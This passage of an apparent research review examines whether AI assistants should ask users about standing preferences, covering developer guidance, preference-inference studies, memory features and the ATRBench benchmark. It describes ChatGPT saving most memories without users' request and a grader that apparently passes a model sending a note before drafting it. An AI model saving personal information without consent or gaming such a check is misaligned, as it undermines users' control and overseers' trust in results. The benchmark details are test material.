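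That comparison applies a window from one set of tasks to behaviour in another. In the office tasks, supplying the goal early hadn't clearly helped. Gulati and colleagues also label GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh when every task had something missing. Their claim that frequent questions didn't guarantee success is better supported, since GPT-5.2 completed 3 per cent of its sessions and Claude 11 per cent. The models may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that Claude's questions were better. All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may time their questions differently.

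Asking only when a task needs the answer can still be very useful. Pu and colleagues chose tool tasks that GPT-5.2 could complete with full instructions. With one detail removed, it completed 45 per cent of them. That rose to 68 per cent when it could ask a simulated user.

### What developers tell their models

The two largest American developers have published guidance close to this position. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is used in training, describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It states that Claude "should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, list checking in or asking more often than necessary during simple tasks done on the user's behalf among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful. If Claude has concerns about a task, they want it to raise them before starting,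 just as a surgeon with concerns should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through.

Askell and Carlsmith come closest to standing rules when they discuss "background desiderata", the unstated standards that a response should meet. Their example is a user's preference that Claude keep to the programming language already in use, which could easily be a standing rule. They tell Claude to pay attention to these standards but don't mention asking about them there. They add that users might not mention these standards even if asked to spell out their goals, which suggests that users would also leave out many of them if asked a general question such as "Do you have any preferences?"

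OpenAI (2025) gives similar instructions in its October 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) leaves more to the model. When the model acts for a user whose instructions are incomplete, OpenAI expects it to fill in the details itself while controlling its effects on the real world.

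The companies' criteria for asking differ slightly. Anthropic's is whether the request is ambiguous, and OpenAI's is whether a wrong assumption would affect the action, which is closer to value of information. These passages neither call for nor forbid questions whose answers only later tasks would use, but a model that has learned to avoid unnecessary questions may well treat a question about standing rules as unnecessary.

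The invitation to a crowded event shows how the difference in wording can matter. The message is clear, with a date, a place and a request for a reply, so an assistant looking for ambiguity has no reason to ask, but one looking for risky assumptions might notice that it is assuming the user likes crowds.

### Whether waiting means never asking

The main objection to waiting to ask is that the right moment may never come, as in the cases covered by Proposition 1 of Wang et al.

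Supporters of waiting can reply that a question prompted by one task can also cover later ones. Suppose the user is booking a long flight, where the right seat is worth 0.20 to them and the burden of being asked is 0.15. Even if it considers only this flight, the assistant has reason to ask. It can then add, "Should I do the same for future flights?" If that adds 0.03 to the burden, and the answer is worth 0.05 on each later flight, a single later flight is enough to justify it. When the assistant was going to ask anyway, widening the question is probably the least burdensome way to learn a standing rule.

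But this doesn't help with the cases in Proposition 1, because an assistant that has no reason to ask about the current flight has no question to widen. To cover these cases, supporters of waiting have to count later flights too, while still waiting until the first one to ask. This position seems stronger than the strict one, since Wang and colleagues' oracle could wait that long without losing anything.

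The assistant also has to detect that it needs the answer. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led models to make a confident wrong assumption, while leaving the detail out entirely sometimes led them to detect that something was missing. A missing standing rule can be harder to detect, because the assistant usually has a sensible default, such as archiving promotional email. One remedy is to ask just after first using a default: "I've archived these. Would you rather I deleted this kind of email?" The user can see what the question is about, and the work can continue without waiting for the answer.

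None of this works if the user is away at the first need and the decision can't wait until they return.

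## The case for inferring preferences or leaving users to write the rules

If an assistant asks about preferences early, the question may be unnecessary, but if it waits, the user may leave before it asks. Inferring preferences and leaving users to write their own rules both avoid this problem because the assistant doesn't ask at all. Supporters of these two approaches agree on little else. Inference requires the assistant to study the user closely, and people who prefer to write their own rules dislike it largely for that reason.

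### From conversations to a profile

People rarely tell a chatbot what they prefer, but they reveal a good deal about it while asking for help with other things. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for help polishing an email that happens to reveal their eating habits. To use that clue, the assistant's software has to extract it, combine it with other clues into a profile, retrieve the relevant part when the user wants a restaurant, and apply it to the choice. Each step can fail. For example, the email may describe someone else's diet, or the model may have "vegetarian" in its context and still suggest a steakhouse.

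Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to do all this with a single note about each user. The model reads the conversation history in chunks. After each chunk, it rewrites the note, using only the old note and the new chunk:

new note = f(old note, next chunk)

The note can be at most about 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model writes it without knowing what the user will ask for later. Inferring preferences therefore also requires predicting which clues will be useful.

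The test used simulated conversations between models and 1,000 invented users. Each multiple-choice question had four reasonable answers, only one of which suited the user, so guessing would score 25 per cent. OpenAI's leading models of 2025 scored between 37 and 48 per cent. The small trained model reached 53 per cent when it read the whole history and 55 per cent when it used only its note.

Newer models would probably do better, but the pattern of errors is a problem for inference in general. The models did worse when a user's preference went against the stereotype for their background, which suggests that they were partly guessing from what similar people like. An assistant's default behaviour already suits people with typical tastes, so the users who most need standing rules are those with unusual tastes, for whom inference was less accurate.

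Accuracy also depends on how directly users express their preferences. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 synthetic users the same preferences in four forms: a direct statement, a mention during a conversation about something else, a hint such as a metaphor or rhetorical question, and a series of experiences spread over several sessions. Models followed the preferences less well as the expression became less direct and as the history grew longer. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped, so in some failures the models could detect a preference but didn't apply it.

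### Inferring a choice the user has never made

Much of what is called inference is looking something up. If a user has booked an aisle seat six times, the assistant only has to find the earlier bookings. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests a harder case. A user books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car, then asks for a flight. The history contains no flights, so the assistant has to work out that the user likes to save money, then book economy class.

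Their benchmark has 4,695 test cases, which vary in how often the right choice appears in the history. The scores below, out of 100, are averages over five models for requests that contained no other clue. Missing and incorrect details both lower the score.

| Right choice in the history | Model reads the whole history | Model uses a checked hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Several times | 49 | 78 |
| Once | 39 | 72 |
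| Never, only related choices | 18 | 32 |

The last column shows a method that Yoon and colleagues call PREFINE. After each session, a model proposes a description of what the user prefers. A second step compares the description with everything the user has done so far and sends it back for revision if the evidence doesn't support it. In a comparison using three of the models, the full method scored 58 on requests with no other clue, but only 13 when it proposed and revised descriptions without checking them.

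Even with checking, the method did poorly when the user had never made the choice before, as in the crowded-event example. The test also made inference fairly easy. It covered only five preferences, such as low cost and energy saving, and Yoon and colleagues built each history to contain more evidence for the preference than against it.

### What a history leaves out

Wang and colleagues argue for asking partly because passive methods can use only what users happen to reveal. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of that limit. It gave seven assistants a fictional phone user's activity log, with 3,051 events, and 130 incomplete requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow." The log shows which restaurant the user means, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests.

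The assistants got 62 to 76 per cent of the decisions right when the log contained the answer, but only 21 to 51 per cent when they needed to ask. A longer log helped only with the first kind. One model, Qwen 3.8-27B, went from 35 to 63 per cent on decisions it could infer when it was given the 50 most relevant events instead of none, while its score on the others barely changed. It also asked for fewer of the details that the full log lacked, requesting 34 per cent of them when it had no log and 21 per cent when it had the full one. A rich history can apparently make an assistant more likely to guess at things the history doesn't cover.

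This result needs care because Ning and colleagues decided in advance what the log would contain. They included stable habits, reasoning that habits leave traces, and left out details of the current occasion. But a stable dislike of crowds leaves no trace if nobody has invited the user anywhere crowded. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when evidence is missing, but not how often evidence of a standing rule is missing in real life. It also shows that assistants can infer wrongly even when the evidence is there. Human reviewers had strengthened weak evidence until it supported a clear preference, and the best assistant still got about a quarter of those decisions wrong.

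Supporters of inference can reply that a dislike of crowds will show up in some of the user's choices, perhaps when they shop or where they go on holiday. Even if it does, the assistant has to apply a preference learned from one kind of decision to another, which was the hardest case for Yoon and colleagues' models.

### How much evidence is enough

A single choice is weak evidence of a user's preferences. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built user profiles from anonymised social media activity, averaging more than 4,000 events per user over 30 days. In almost 64 per cent of these events, the user skipped something. They point out that a skip may mean dislike, but the user may also have been busy or distracted.

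They therefore accepted a long-term preference only after a lot of supporting evidence. An explicit action, such as a like, counted for one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering over a post, counted for half a point. The threshold was 20 points for explicit evidence and 50 for implicit evidence, equivalent to 20 explicit actions or 100 implicit ones.

Jiang and colleagues chose these numbers to suit their data, and a refused invitation probably reveals more than a like. Still, someone who receives two invitations a month would need ten months to refuse 20 of them. Inference works best for frequent decisions, such as what to do with promotional email. Asking a single question also becomes worthwhile soonest for those decisions, so inference helps least with rare decisions, where asking is also hardest to justify.

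More evidence may not settle the matter anyway, because refused festivals can reflect either a dislike of crowds (A) or a shortage of money (B). By Bayes' rule, after n refusals of expensive festivals, and assuming that each refusal is independent once the explanation is fixed,

odds of A over B = starting odds × (chance of refusing if A ÷ chance of refusing if B)ⁿ

If people of both kinds would refuse nine festivals in ten, the fraction equals 1, and a hundred refusals don't change the odds. The user's response to a free street party would distinguish between the explanations, but that is the invitation the assistant has to answer.

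The best reply is that the assistant doesn't always need to know the reason. It can refuse another expensive festival, since either explanation would justify that, and let the user decide about the street party. This is sensible, but it leaves the user with the difficult decisions and fails if the user is away. Habits can also change, and all 25 models tested in *HorizonBench* (2026) chose outdated preferences too often.

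### Learning from corrections

An assistant can get better evidence of a user's preferences by acting and letting the user correct it than by asking. The user has to make an effort only when something has gone wrong, and the correction concerns a real result rather than a hypothetical one.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking first. The study used 40 simulated users of a household robot, who wanted things like a favourite drink, and 20 simulated online shoppers. Each version of the assistant practised with the users and then handled new requests without feedback. The table gives the percentage of those new requests each version got right.

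| Version of the assistant | Household | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 27.8 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 34.4 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 38.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 41.3 |

Corrections taught the assistant more than questions did, and adding questions to corrections raised the final score by less than three points. Asking helped more on the first attempts at the practice tasks, where the versions that could ask made far fewer mistakes than the version that relied on corrections, which had to learn from its errors.

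Once the version that only asked had stored an answer, it no longer treated similar requests as ambiguous, so it stopped asking even when the answer didn't apply. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an assistant learns that a user's favourite drink is Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy, even though she prefers tea at those times. An assistant that doesn't ask will keep making this mistake unless she corrects it. When the simulated users' preferences later changed, the household version that only asked did worse than the one with no memory.

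Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that asking is necessary. They call a task ambiguous if the assistant's best choice, given what it knows, still has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. If a share γ of T tasks is ambiguous, an assistant that never asks makes mistakes in proportion to γT. Asking k questions, each of which divides the possibilities evenly among m answers, reduces the expected number of mistakes by a factor of about mᵏ. One such question with four possible answers would cut 100 mistakes to about 25. But the result follows almost directly from the definition of ambiguity, and the proof doesn't show how quickly corrections would resolve that ambiguity, which they evidently did fairly well in the household experiment.

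This is good evidence for relying on corrections when mistakes are visible and easy to fix. The simulated users pointed out the assistant's errors, but many real people would accept the wrong drink without saying anything. Getting the wrong drink also did no harm. The experiment tested clarifying questions about the current request, so its results don't show how questions about standing rules would have compared.

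Giving feedback can become a burden. In Kim, Choi and colleagues' *ProPerSim* (2025), a home assistant learned from ratings of its suggestions by 32 simulated residents, and its average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. Simulated residents don't get tired of rating suggestions, but a person might well prefer to answer a few questions.

### Turning one correction into a rule

A correction has to become a rule before it can help with later tasks, and its scope is often unclear. If a programmer tells an assistant to "clean temporary files before finishing," the instruction might apply to this job, this project or all future work. *LiveAsset* (2026) adds that a correction may identify a problem without revealing what the user wanted instead. "Not that restaurant" could be about the price, the noise or the food.

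*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that deals with scope explicitly. It looks for a correction in the user's message and uses the recent conversation to interpret it. It then decides whether the request should last and where it applies, records any conditions and exceptions, and compares the result with its existing rules. Where possible, it also prepares a check to detect violations in later work. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the software doesn't activate the rule. This is cautious, but the user may have to repeat the correction. Asking "Always, or just for this project?" would take little extra effort to answer, since the user is already thinking about the matter.

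### Rules that users write themselves

People who write their own rules disclose only what they want to, whereas inference can reveal things users never meant to share. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that inferring unstated preferences is a form of profiling, which a company could use to steer people's choices.

By late 2026, the main assistants all let users write or edit standing rules. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends that users put their role, preferred tone and usual formats in custom instructions. It also suggests the instruction "Ask clarifying questions if requirements are unclear", so users can set a rule for when the assistant should ask questions. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar list for Gemini and gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example. Tom's Guide's *Claude just got a major personalization upgrade*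 reports that Claude users can write general preferences and separate instructions for a project.

Editable memory is a middle option, in which the assistant infers preferences and the user can correct them. ChatGPT can summarise what it has learned about a user, who can type a correction or highlight a passage and change it. According to OpenAI, it may also list the sources behind a personalised response, such as an old chat or a saved memory, and let the user mark one as irrelevant. Claude keeps short files on separate topics, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says users can read, edit or delete each one. Claude adds to these files during a chat without being told to, but Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* says users can also tell it to "remember this".

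These controls are less complete than they may appear. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details that ChatGPT may still use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. A ChatGPT user complained in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, that rules they had deliberately saved were partly or completely missing after the product began to rely on summaries. One complaint doesn't establish how common the problem is, but it illustrates why people who write precise rules may not want software to paraphrase them.

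Assistants also don't reliably follow written rules. Zhou and colleagues took 19 tasks from real programming sessions in which an assistant had gone against a user's correction, and tested whether six models would respect the users' preferences. The models complied 32 per cent of the time with no rules, 55 per cent with a full list of written rules in context, and 54 per cent with only the relevant rules. When software checked the work against the same relevant rules, compliance rose to 70 per cent. Zhou and colleagues chose cases that had already gone wrong, so these rates are probably lower than in ordinary use, but they suggest that users who write rules also need software to enforce them.

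It is hard to tell how many users write their own rules. OpenAI offers custom instructions on every plan, but its help page gives no figure for how many users write them. Counting saved memories wouldn't settle this, because ChatGPT can create those itself.

Even a willing user may not know what to write. Someone who wants promotional email deleted has no reason to say so until they discover that the assistant archives it. Supporters of written rules can answer that people will add a rule after the first mistake, when they know what they want. That is a good answer for email, since the user loses almost nothing by waiting. It doesn't work for the crowded event, because the user wanted to avoid even the first mistake.

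An assistant could use inferred preferences to draft rules for the user to approve. Yoon and colleagues recommend something similar, that products show users the inferred preference in plain language so they can correct it. Much depends on what happens if the user does nothing. If the assistant asks whether to adopt a rule, the rule doesn't apply until the user agrees. If it puts the rule in an editable summary, the rule can apply until the user objects, and a user who never opens the settings page may not know it exists.

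## How often deployed assistants ask

No company or research group appears to have published a count of how often a deployed assistant asks users about standing rules. Researchers have counted such questions in controlled tests, but mostly with simulated users. The published data from real use cover clarifying questions during programming work, approval prompts, and the memories ChatGPT saves about people. These data can at least narrow down where questions about standing rules might occur and how common they could be.

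### Questions during programming work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest sample, 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Each session consists of turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but the increase was less steep. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. On the more complex tasks, Claude asked more often than users interrupted, so it presumably asked in more than 5 per cent of those turns.

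Anthropic also had Claude read a sample of 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons why it had stopped. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% |
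| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Anthropic describes none of these as a question about the user's lasting preferences. The last is a permission request, and the others concern what the current task needs. The shares add up to 92 per cent, so standing-rule questions could account for some of the remaining 8 per cent. A few may also be counted in the listed categories. For example, the classifier would probably count "Which of these two test libraries should I use, here and in future?" as a choice between approaches.

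The list also covers only reasons for stopping work. In the drafted-reply example, the assistant had already sent the message when it asked whether to draft such messages first in future. A classifier identifying why that turn ended would probably record that the task was done. This method is therefore most likely to miss the questions most clearly meant for later tasks.

Anthropic interprets the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before changing anything, may also affect how often it asks.

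### A lower count from public sessions

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found far fewer questions in *SWE-chat*. They gathered sessions from open-source developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to make the records public. The collection, first released in April 2026, held almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts by September. To compare their results with Anthropic's, they counted clarifying questions and interruptions in Claude Code sessions only. Claude asked for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the final code it had written. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, so newer models don't seem to have changed them much.

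In Anthropic's data, Claude asked more often than users interrupted, whereas here it asked less often. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate surprising. The tasks may account for some of the gap, since agents asked in 6.8 per cent of turns when the user wanted code written but in 2.7 per cent when the user wanted code explained or tested. The developers were also early adopters of a new tool, and about 16 per cent of the sessions came from Entire's own code repository, so they may have given more precise instructions that left less to clarify.

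The two teams may also have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues' example of a stop for clarification uses Claude Code's question tool, which gives the user a set of options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions that Claude asked in ordinary messages, including any about standing rules that it added after finishing the work.

Across all the agents in the collection, the question tool accounted for 8,601 of about 2 million tool calls, or 0.4 per cent. The agents used it roughly once every 27 prompts. Sessions averaged about 13 prompts, so a developer would see the tool about once every two sessions.

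Together, the two studies give a very rough estimate of how often Claude asks standing-rule questions during the work. If Claude stops to ask in 3 per cent of turns, and all of the unlisted 8 per cent of reasons were standing-rule questions, they would come up in about one turn in 400, or about once every 30 sessions. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out questions that Claude asked after finishing or included in other questions, but it could equally be close to zero. Because the transcripts are public, a researcher could find the actual rate for these developers by searching for questions that fit Wu and colleagues' definition.

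### What users supply without a question

Programming assistants get far more information from users' objections than from asking questions. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label each prompt that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They found such pushback after about 46 per cent of prompts, around 15 times the rate at which Claude asked for clarification. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which was the reason for 32 per cent of interruptions.

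Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents' ability to work alone may be growing faster than their judgement about when to ask, leaving users to compensate. The amount of pushback is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that a question would have helped. "It's still crashing" reports a bug that no question about preferences would have prevented. "You changed the wrong file" is about one task, while "I told you to use the other package manager" might point to a standing rule. The pushback labels are also imperfect, since the model's labels matched those of human annotators in 79 out of 100 cases.

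These figures support one part of the case for learning from corrections, the claim that users often correct their assistants, at least in programming. Developers quickly find out whether code runs and have good reason to complain when it doesn't, whereas someone whose assistant archived a promotional email may never notice.

### Newer data on who decides

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which programming language to use.

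Many standing rules in programming concern execution, where Claude usually makes the decisions. For example, a user may always want pnpm instead of npm, or two spaces of indentation. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, so Claude had many chances to break a rule it didn't know. But the classifier recorded who made each decision, not whether Claude had asked, so a choice the user made in response to a question could look the same as one the user volunteered.

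*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. It measures how intensively people use Codex by output, task length, reusable instructions, running time and the number of agents working at once, but not by how often Codex asks questions. Usage figures for written rules are scarce, but the paper reports a related one, that 26.6 per cent of users employed "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. This isn't the share of users who write standing rules, because a skill typically explains how to carry out a procedure, and the person using it may not have written it. It does suggest that a sizeable minority are willing to work from stored instructions.

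More than 10 per cent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Questions are probably more of a burden for these users, who may have to recall which job each question is about. But if an answer applied to every agent, they would only have to give it once.

Johnston and colleagues also show that the programming data represent little of ordinary use. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks to mid-June 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of those with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of those with accounts belonging to organisations. How often ChatGPT asks people about their lasting preferences in everyday conversation could be quite different from how often a programming tool does.

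### Approval prompts

The clearest standing-rule question in common use is the approval prompt that lets the user skip future requests, such as Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" option. Users can easily answer it well because they can see the actual command. If Claude runs a project's tests 20 times, a lasting approval on the first run replaces 19 further requests.

The software generates this question, so it doesn't depend on the model deciding to ask. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, so new users see approval prompts early and often. Anthropic hasn't published how often those prompts offer lasting approval or how often users choose it.

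Anthropic reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with automatic approval of all its actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that trust builds gradually, but acknowledges that some users may be changing default settings they never liked.

The users at the upper end are not typical. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing over control may have stopped using the tool long before reaching 750 sessions.

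Full automatic approval is a very broad standing rule about what Claude may do, and it removes the prompts through which a user could have set narrower rules. Someone who is happy to let Claude run tests but wants to approve every deletion can set that up by answering prompts one at a time, but they may tire of the prompts first and switch them all off. The figures can't show how many people switched them off out of trust and how many out of impatience.

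Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they continue to pay attention. Anthropic's explanation is that they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Developers who build their own products on Claude show a similar pattern. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent in highly complex ones, and Anthropic warns that its classifier tends to overestimate involvement. As the work gets harder, Claude Code asks more often what the user wants, while people seem to approve a smaller share of what Claude does.

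Stored permissions have a similar effect at Cursor, the company behind another programming assistant. Cursor uses a classifier to allow or block its agent's actions, but only a small share of actions need this review, because many commands are already on a list of permitted ones or run in a sandbox, an environment that limits the damage they can do. Standing rules are supposed to work this way, with one decision settling many later cases, although these rules cover only permissions.

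### Memories that nobody requested

Outside programming, the best evidence comes from ChatGPT histories that users donated to researchers. If ChatGPT regularly asked users what it should remember, their answers should appear in these histories just before it saved a memory.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in total. The histories record every save as a call to an internal tool, so the team could trace each memory to the user message that came before it.

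They then searched those messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They detected a request in 84 cases, about 4 per cent, and attributed the other 96 per cent to ChatGPT acting on its own. The search found requests from only 25 of the participants. In one example, a user writes "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves it without being told to.

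Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the exercise with histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated in February 2026. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users. Their list of phrases covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To allow for typing errors, they accepted any message at least 80 per cent similar to a listed phrase. A looser threshold misclassified casual questions such as "do you remember the news?" as commands. They classified 4.64 per cent of the updates as responses to a command and 95.36 per cent as automatic.

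The two results are strikingly close given how different the participants were. They don't confirm each other's method, though, because both teams looked for an explicit command in the user's last message. This test can go wrong in several ways:

- If ChatGPT had asked, "Shall I remember that you're vegetarian?" and the user had replied "Yes, please", the reply would contain none of the listed terms, and the save would count as automatic.
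- A user who writes "From now on, answer in British English" is plainly stating a standing rule, but a search for words such as "remember" and "save" could miss it.
- In the other direction, "How do I save this spreadsheet?" contains one of the terms and isn't about memory at all.

The absence of a command therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT never asked for confirmation. Zaman and Hoque claim more than their test supports when they write that ChatGPT extracted over 95 per cent of entries without users' prompts or consent. The audits do show that people rarely tell ChatGPT explicitly to remember something, and that it saves a great deal anyway. It probably seldom asks first, since OpenAI says ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". But neither audit reports how often ChatGPT asked. The donated histories include ChatGPT's messages, so the researchers who hold them could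 count its questions.

Not every memory is a standing rule either. Dash and colleagues quote one recording that a user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject, which does not settle any recurring decision. They used a language model to sort the memories and found psychological information in 52 per cent. Of those, 73 per cent expressed desires, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals and so covers about 38 per cent of all the memories. Some of these are too vague to act on, such as one user's wish to make meaningful changes in his life.

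### Silently, with a notice or after confirmation

An assistant can save a preference without telling the user, tell the user after saving it, or ask first. Only asking first counts as a standing-rule question. The table compares the main products, using descriptions from their makers and from Zaman and Hoque.

| Product | What leads to a save | How the user can find out | Must the user agree first? |
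|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, separate saved memories | The user's request or ChatGPT's own selection | Sometimes a notice; a list in the settings | No |
| ChatGPT, memory summary | Information drawn from past chats | By opening the summary | No |
| Claude | The user's request or Claude's own selection | By opening its topic files | No |
| Gemini, saved information | The user adds an instruction | By opening the list | The user supplies it |
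| Claude Code, saved permissions | The user picks the lasting option in a prompt | The prompt displays what it covers | Yes |

ChatGPT can display a "memory updated" message when it saves something, but when Zaman and Hoque tried the product themselves, the message didn't appear every time. They couldn't tell from the donated data how often real users had seen it. Even a reliable notice would leave the user to read it, judge whether the memory is right and change it if it isn't.

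According to Zaman and Hoque, OpenAI had made the memory summary the default by September 2026, and users no longer see individual entries unless they switch back to the older system. As far as they know, the data users can export no longer contain memory entries either. Both audits therefore describe a system that is no longer the default, and nobody can repeat them in the same way on the new one. The older system saved a memory in response to a particular message, so the assistant could have added a question to its reply. The new one works in the background and combines information from many conversations, so there may be no obvious moment to ask.

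Comparisons with other companies are less certain. Zaman and Hoque describe Claude as relying mainly on material that users provide and manage themselves, but they found no memory records in its exported data to check this against. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude adds to its files during a chat without being told to, which makes it more like ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque also found no separate memory field for Gemini. Google leaves it to users to add to their list of saved information, although Gemini can also refer to past chats.

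None of the general-purpose assistants in the table has a documented step in which it proposes a memory and waits for the user to approve it, though any of them may still ask in conversation. For health information, Zaman and Hoque recommend a short chat message that shows what the assistant has saved, with buttons to undo or edit it. The user would not have to answer a question, but the memory would remain if they ignored the message.

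The audits give a rough estimate of how many questions ChatGPT would have asked if it had confirmed every memory. Dash and colleagues' 65 participants with memories had about 32 each. All participants had at least 90 days of active use, so they would have averaged no more than about one question every three days. Asking only about memories that expressed a preference or goal would have reduced the 32 questions to about 12. Zaman and Hoque's users had about nine updates each, although that may understate the number of separate facts because the researchers grouped updates by conversation. Heavy users could have faced many more questions than these averages.

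## How often models ask in controlled tests, and whether they ask about the right things

Records of real use can show how often an assistant asked, but not whether it should have, because nobody has a list of the preferences each user left unstated. In a controlled test, researchers can write that list, hide it from the assistant and see which preferences it uncovers. Wu and colleagues built ATRBench this way. They compared it with eight other tests of personal or proactive assistants and found that none both let the assistant ask and scored its questions by their effect on later tasks.

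### How ATRBench works

ATRBench has 20 simulated users, each based on a synthetic profile of a person in the United States. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote possible standing rules for each user, and Wu and colleagues kept the 284 that passed their checks, 11 to 19 per user. The rules cover travel, reservations, shopping, scheduling, documents and messages.

In the first phase, the user is online and the model under test helps with everyday tasks such as booking a restaurant. This phase has 568 learning sessions, two for every rule. GPT-5.4 plays the user, working from a short biography and a description of the current task. It isn't given the hidden rules, so it can't mention one by accident, but it also can't object when the assistant breaks one.

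In the second phase, the user is offline, so the model can't ask anything. It attempts 284 tasks, each of which depends on one hidden rule, and can read the transcripts of the learning sessions. A program compares the model's action with the one the rule requires.

A model wrote the learning sessions without access to the rules, so the sessions don't lead up to particular questions. Still, for 205 of the 284 rules, at least one session called for the kind of action the rule covers, such as placing an order, which gave the assistant an opening to ask. An assistant that asks only about matters close to the current task would have had less reason to ask about the other 79.

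Two more models check the assistant's questions. The first checks each message to the user for a standing-rule question. If there is one, the second compares it with the user's hidden rules. It counts a hit only if a rule covers the situation in the question and settles the choice the question raises. After a hit, the user's reply includes a prepared answer that states the rule; after a miss, the user says "no strong preference there - your call".

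Wu and colleagues ran each model under four conditions:

- **No instruction.** The model reads nothing about standing rules.
- **Permission.** The model reads the four-part definition of a standing rule and learns that it may ask about one. A note adds that asking uses up the user's patience and that a question which finds a rule prevents later errors.
- **Required question.** The model reads the same definition and must ask exactly one standing-rule question per session, once the current task is largely finished.
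- **Oracle.** The model skips the learning sessions and receives the relevant rule before each later task.

Even with no instruction, the model is told that it is the user's long-term personal assistant and will serve the same person across many tasks, so a lack of that information can't explain a failure to ask about the future.

### One question, from asking to use

The question described at the start, about always drafting certain messages first, comes from one of the example transcripts. The first checking model would mark it as a standing-rule question because it concerns future messages, and the second would match it to the hidden rule about drafts. The user's prepared answer asked for drafts of anything editorial or culturally sensitive, and it was then added to the text the model reads in every later session.

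Wu and colleagues don't print the later task for this rule. Under their instructions for writing such tasks, the request can't contain the word "draft", because that would reveal the answer, so it might ask the assistant to send someone "a quick note". Without the rule, a model will probably send the note. If the rule is in its transcripts, the model still has to find the old exchange, recognise that this note is culturally sensitive and choose the drafting tool.

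For the 59 rules that settle which tool to use, the program checks that last step by looking for the first use of the right tool, and it ignores what the model did with other tools. A model that sent the note and then saved a draft would apparently pass, even though the user could no longer revise the note before it went out. This could raise scores a little in every condition.

### What eight models did

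The first four columns of figures show the percentage of later tasks each model passed. The last two show the number of standing-rule questions it asked per session when it was allowed to ask, and the percentage of its questions that were about a hidden rule when it was required to ask.

| Model | No instruction | Permission | Required question | Oracle | Questions per session (permission) | Hit rate (required) |
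|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 | 0.01 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 | 0.14 | 8.9 |
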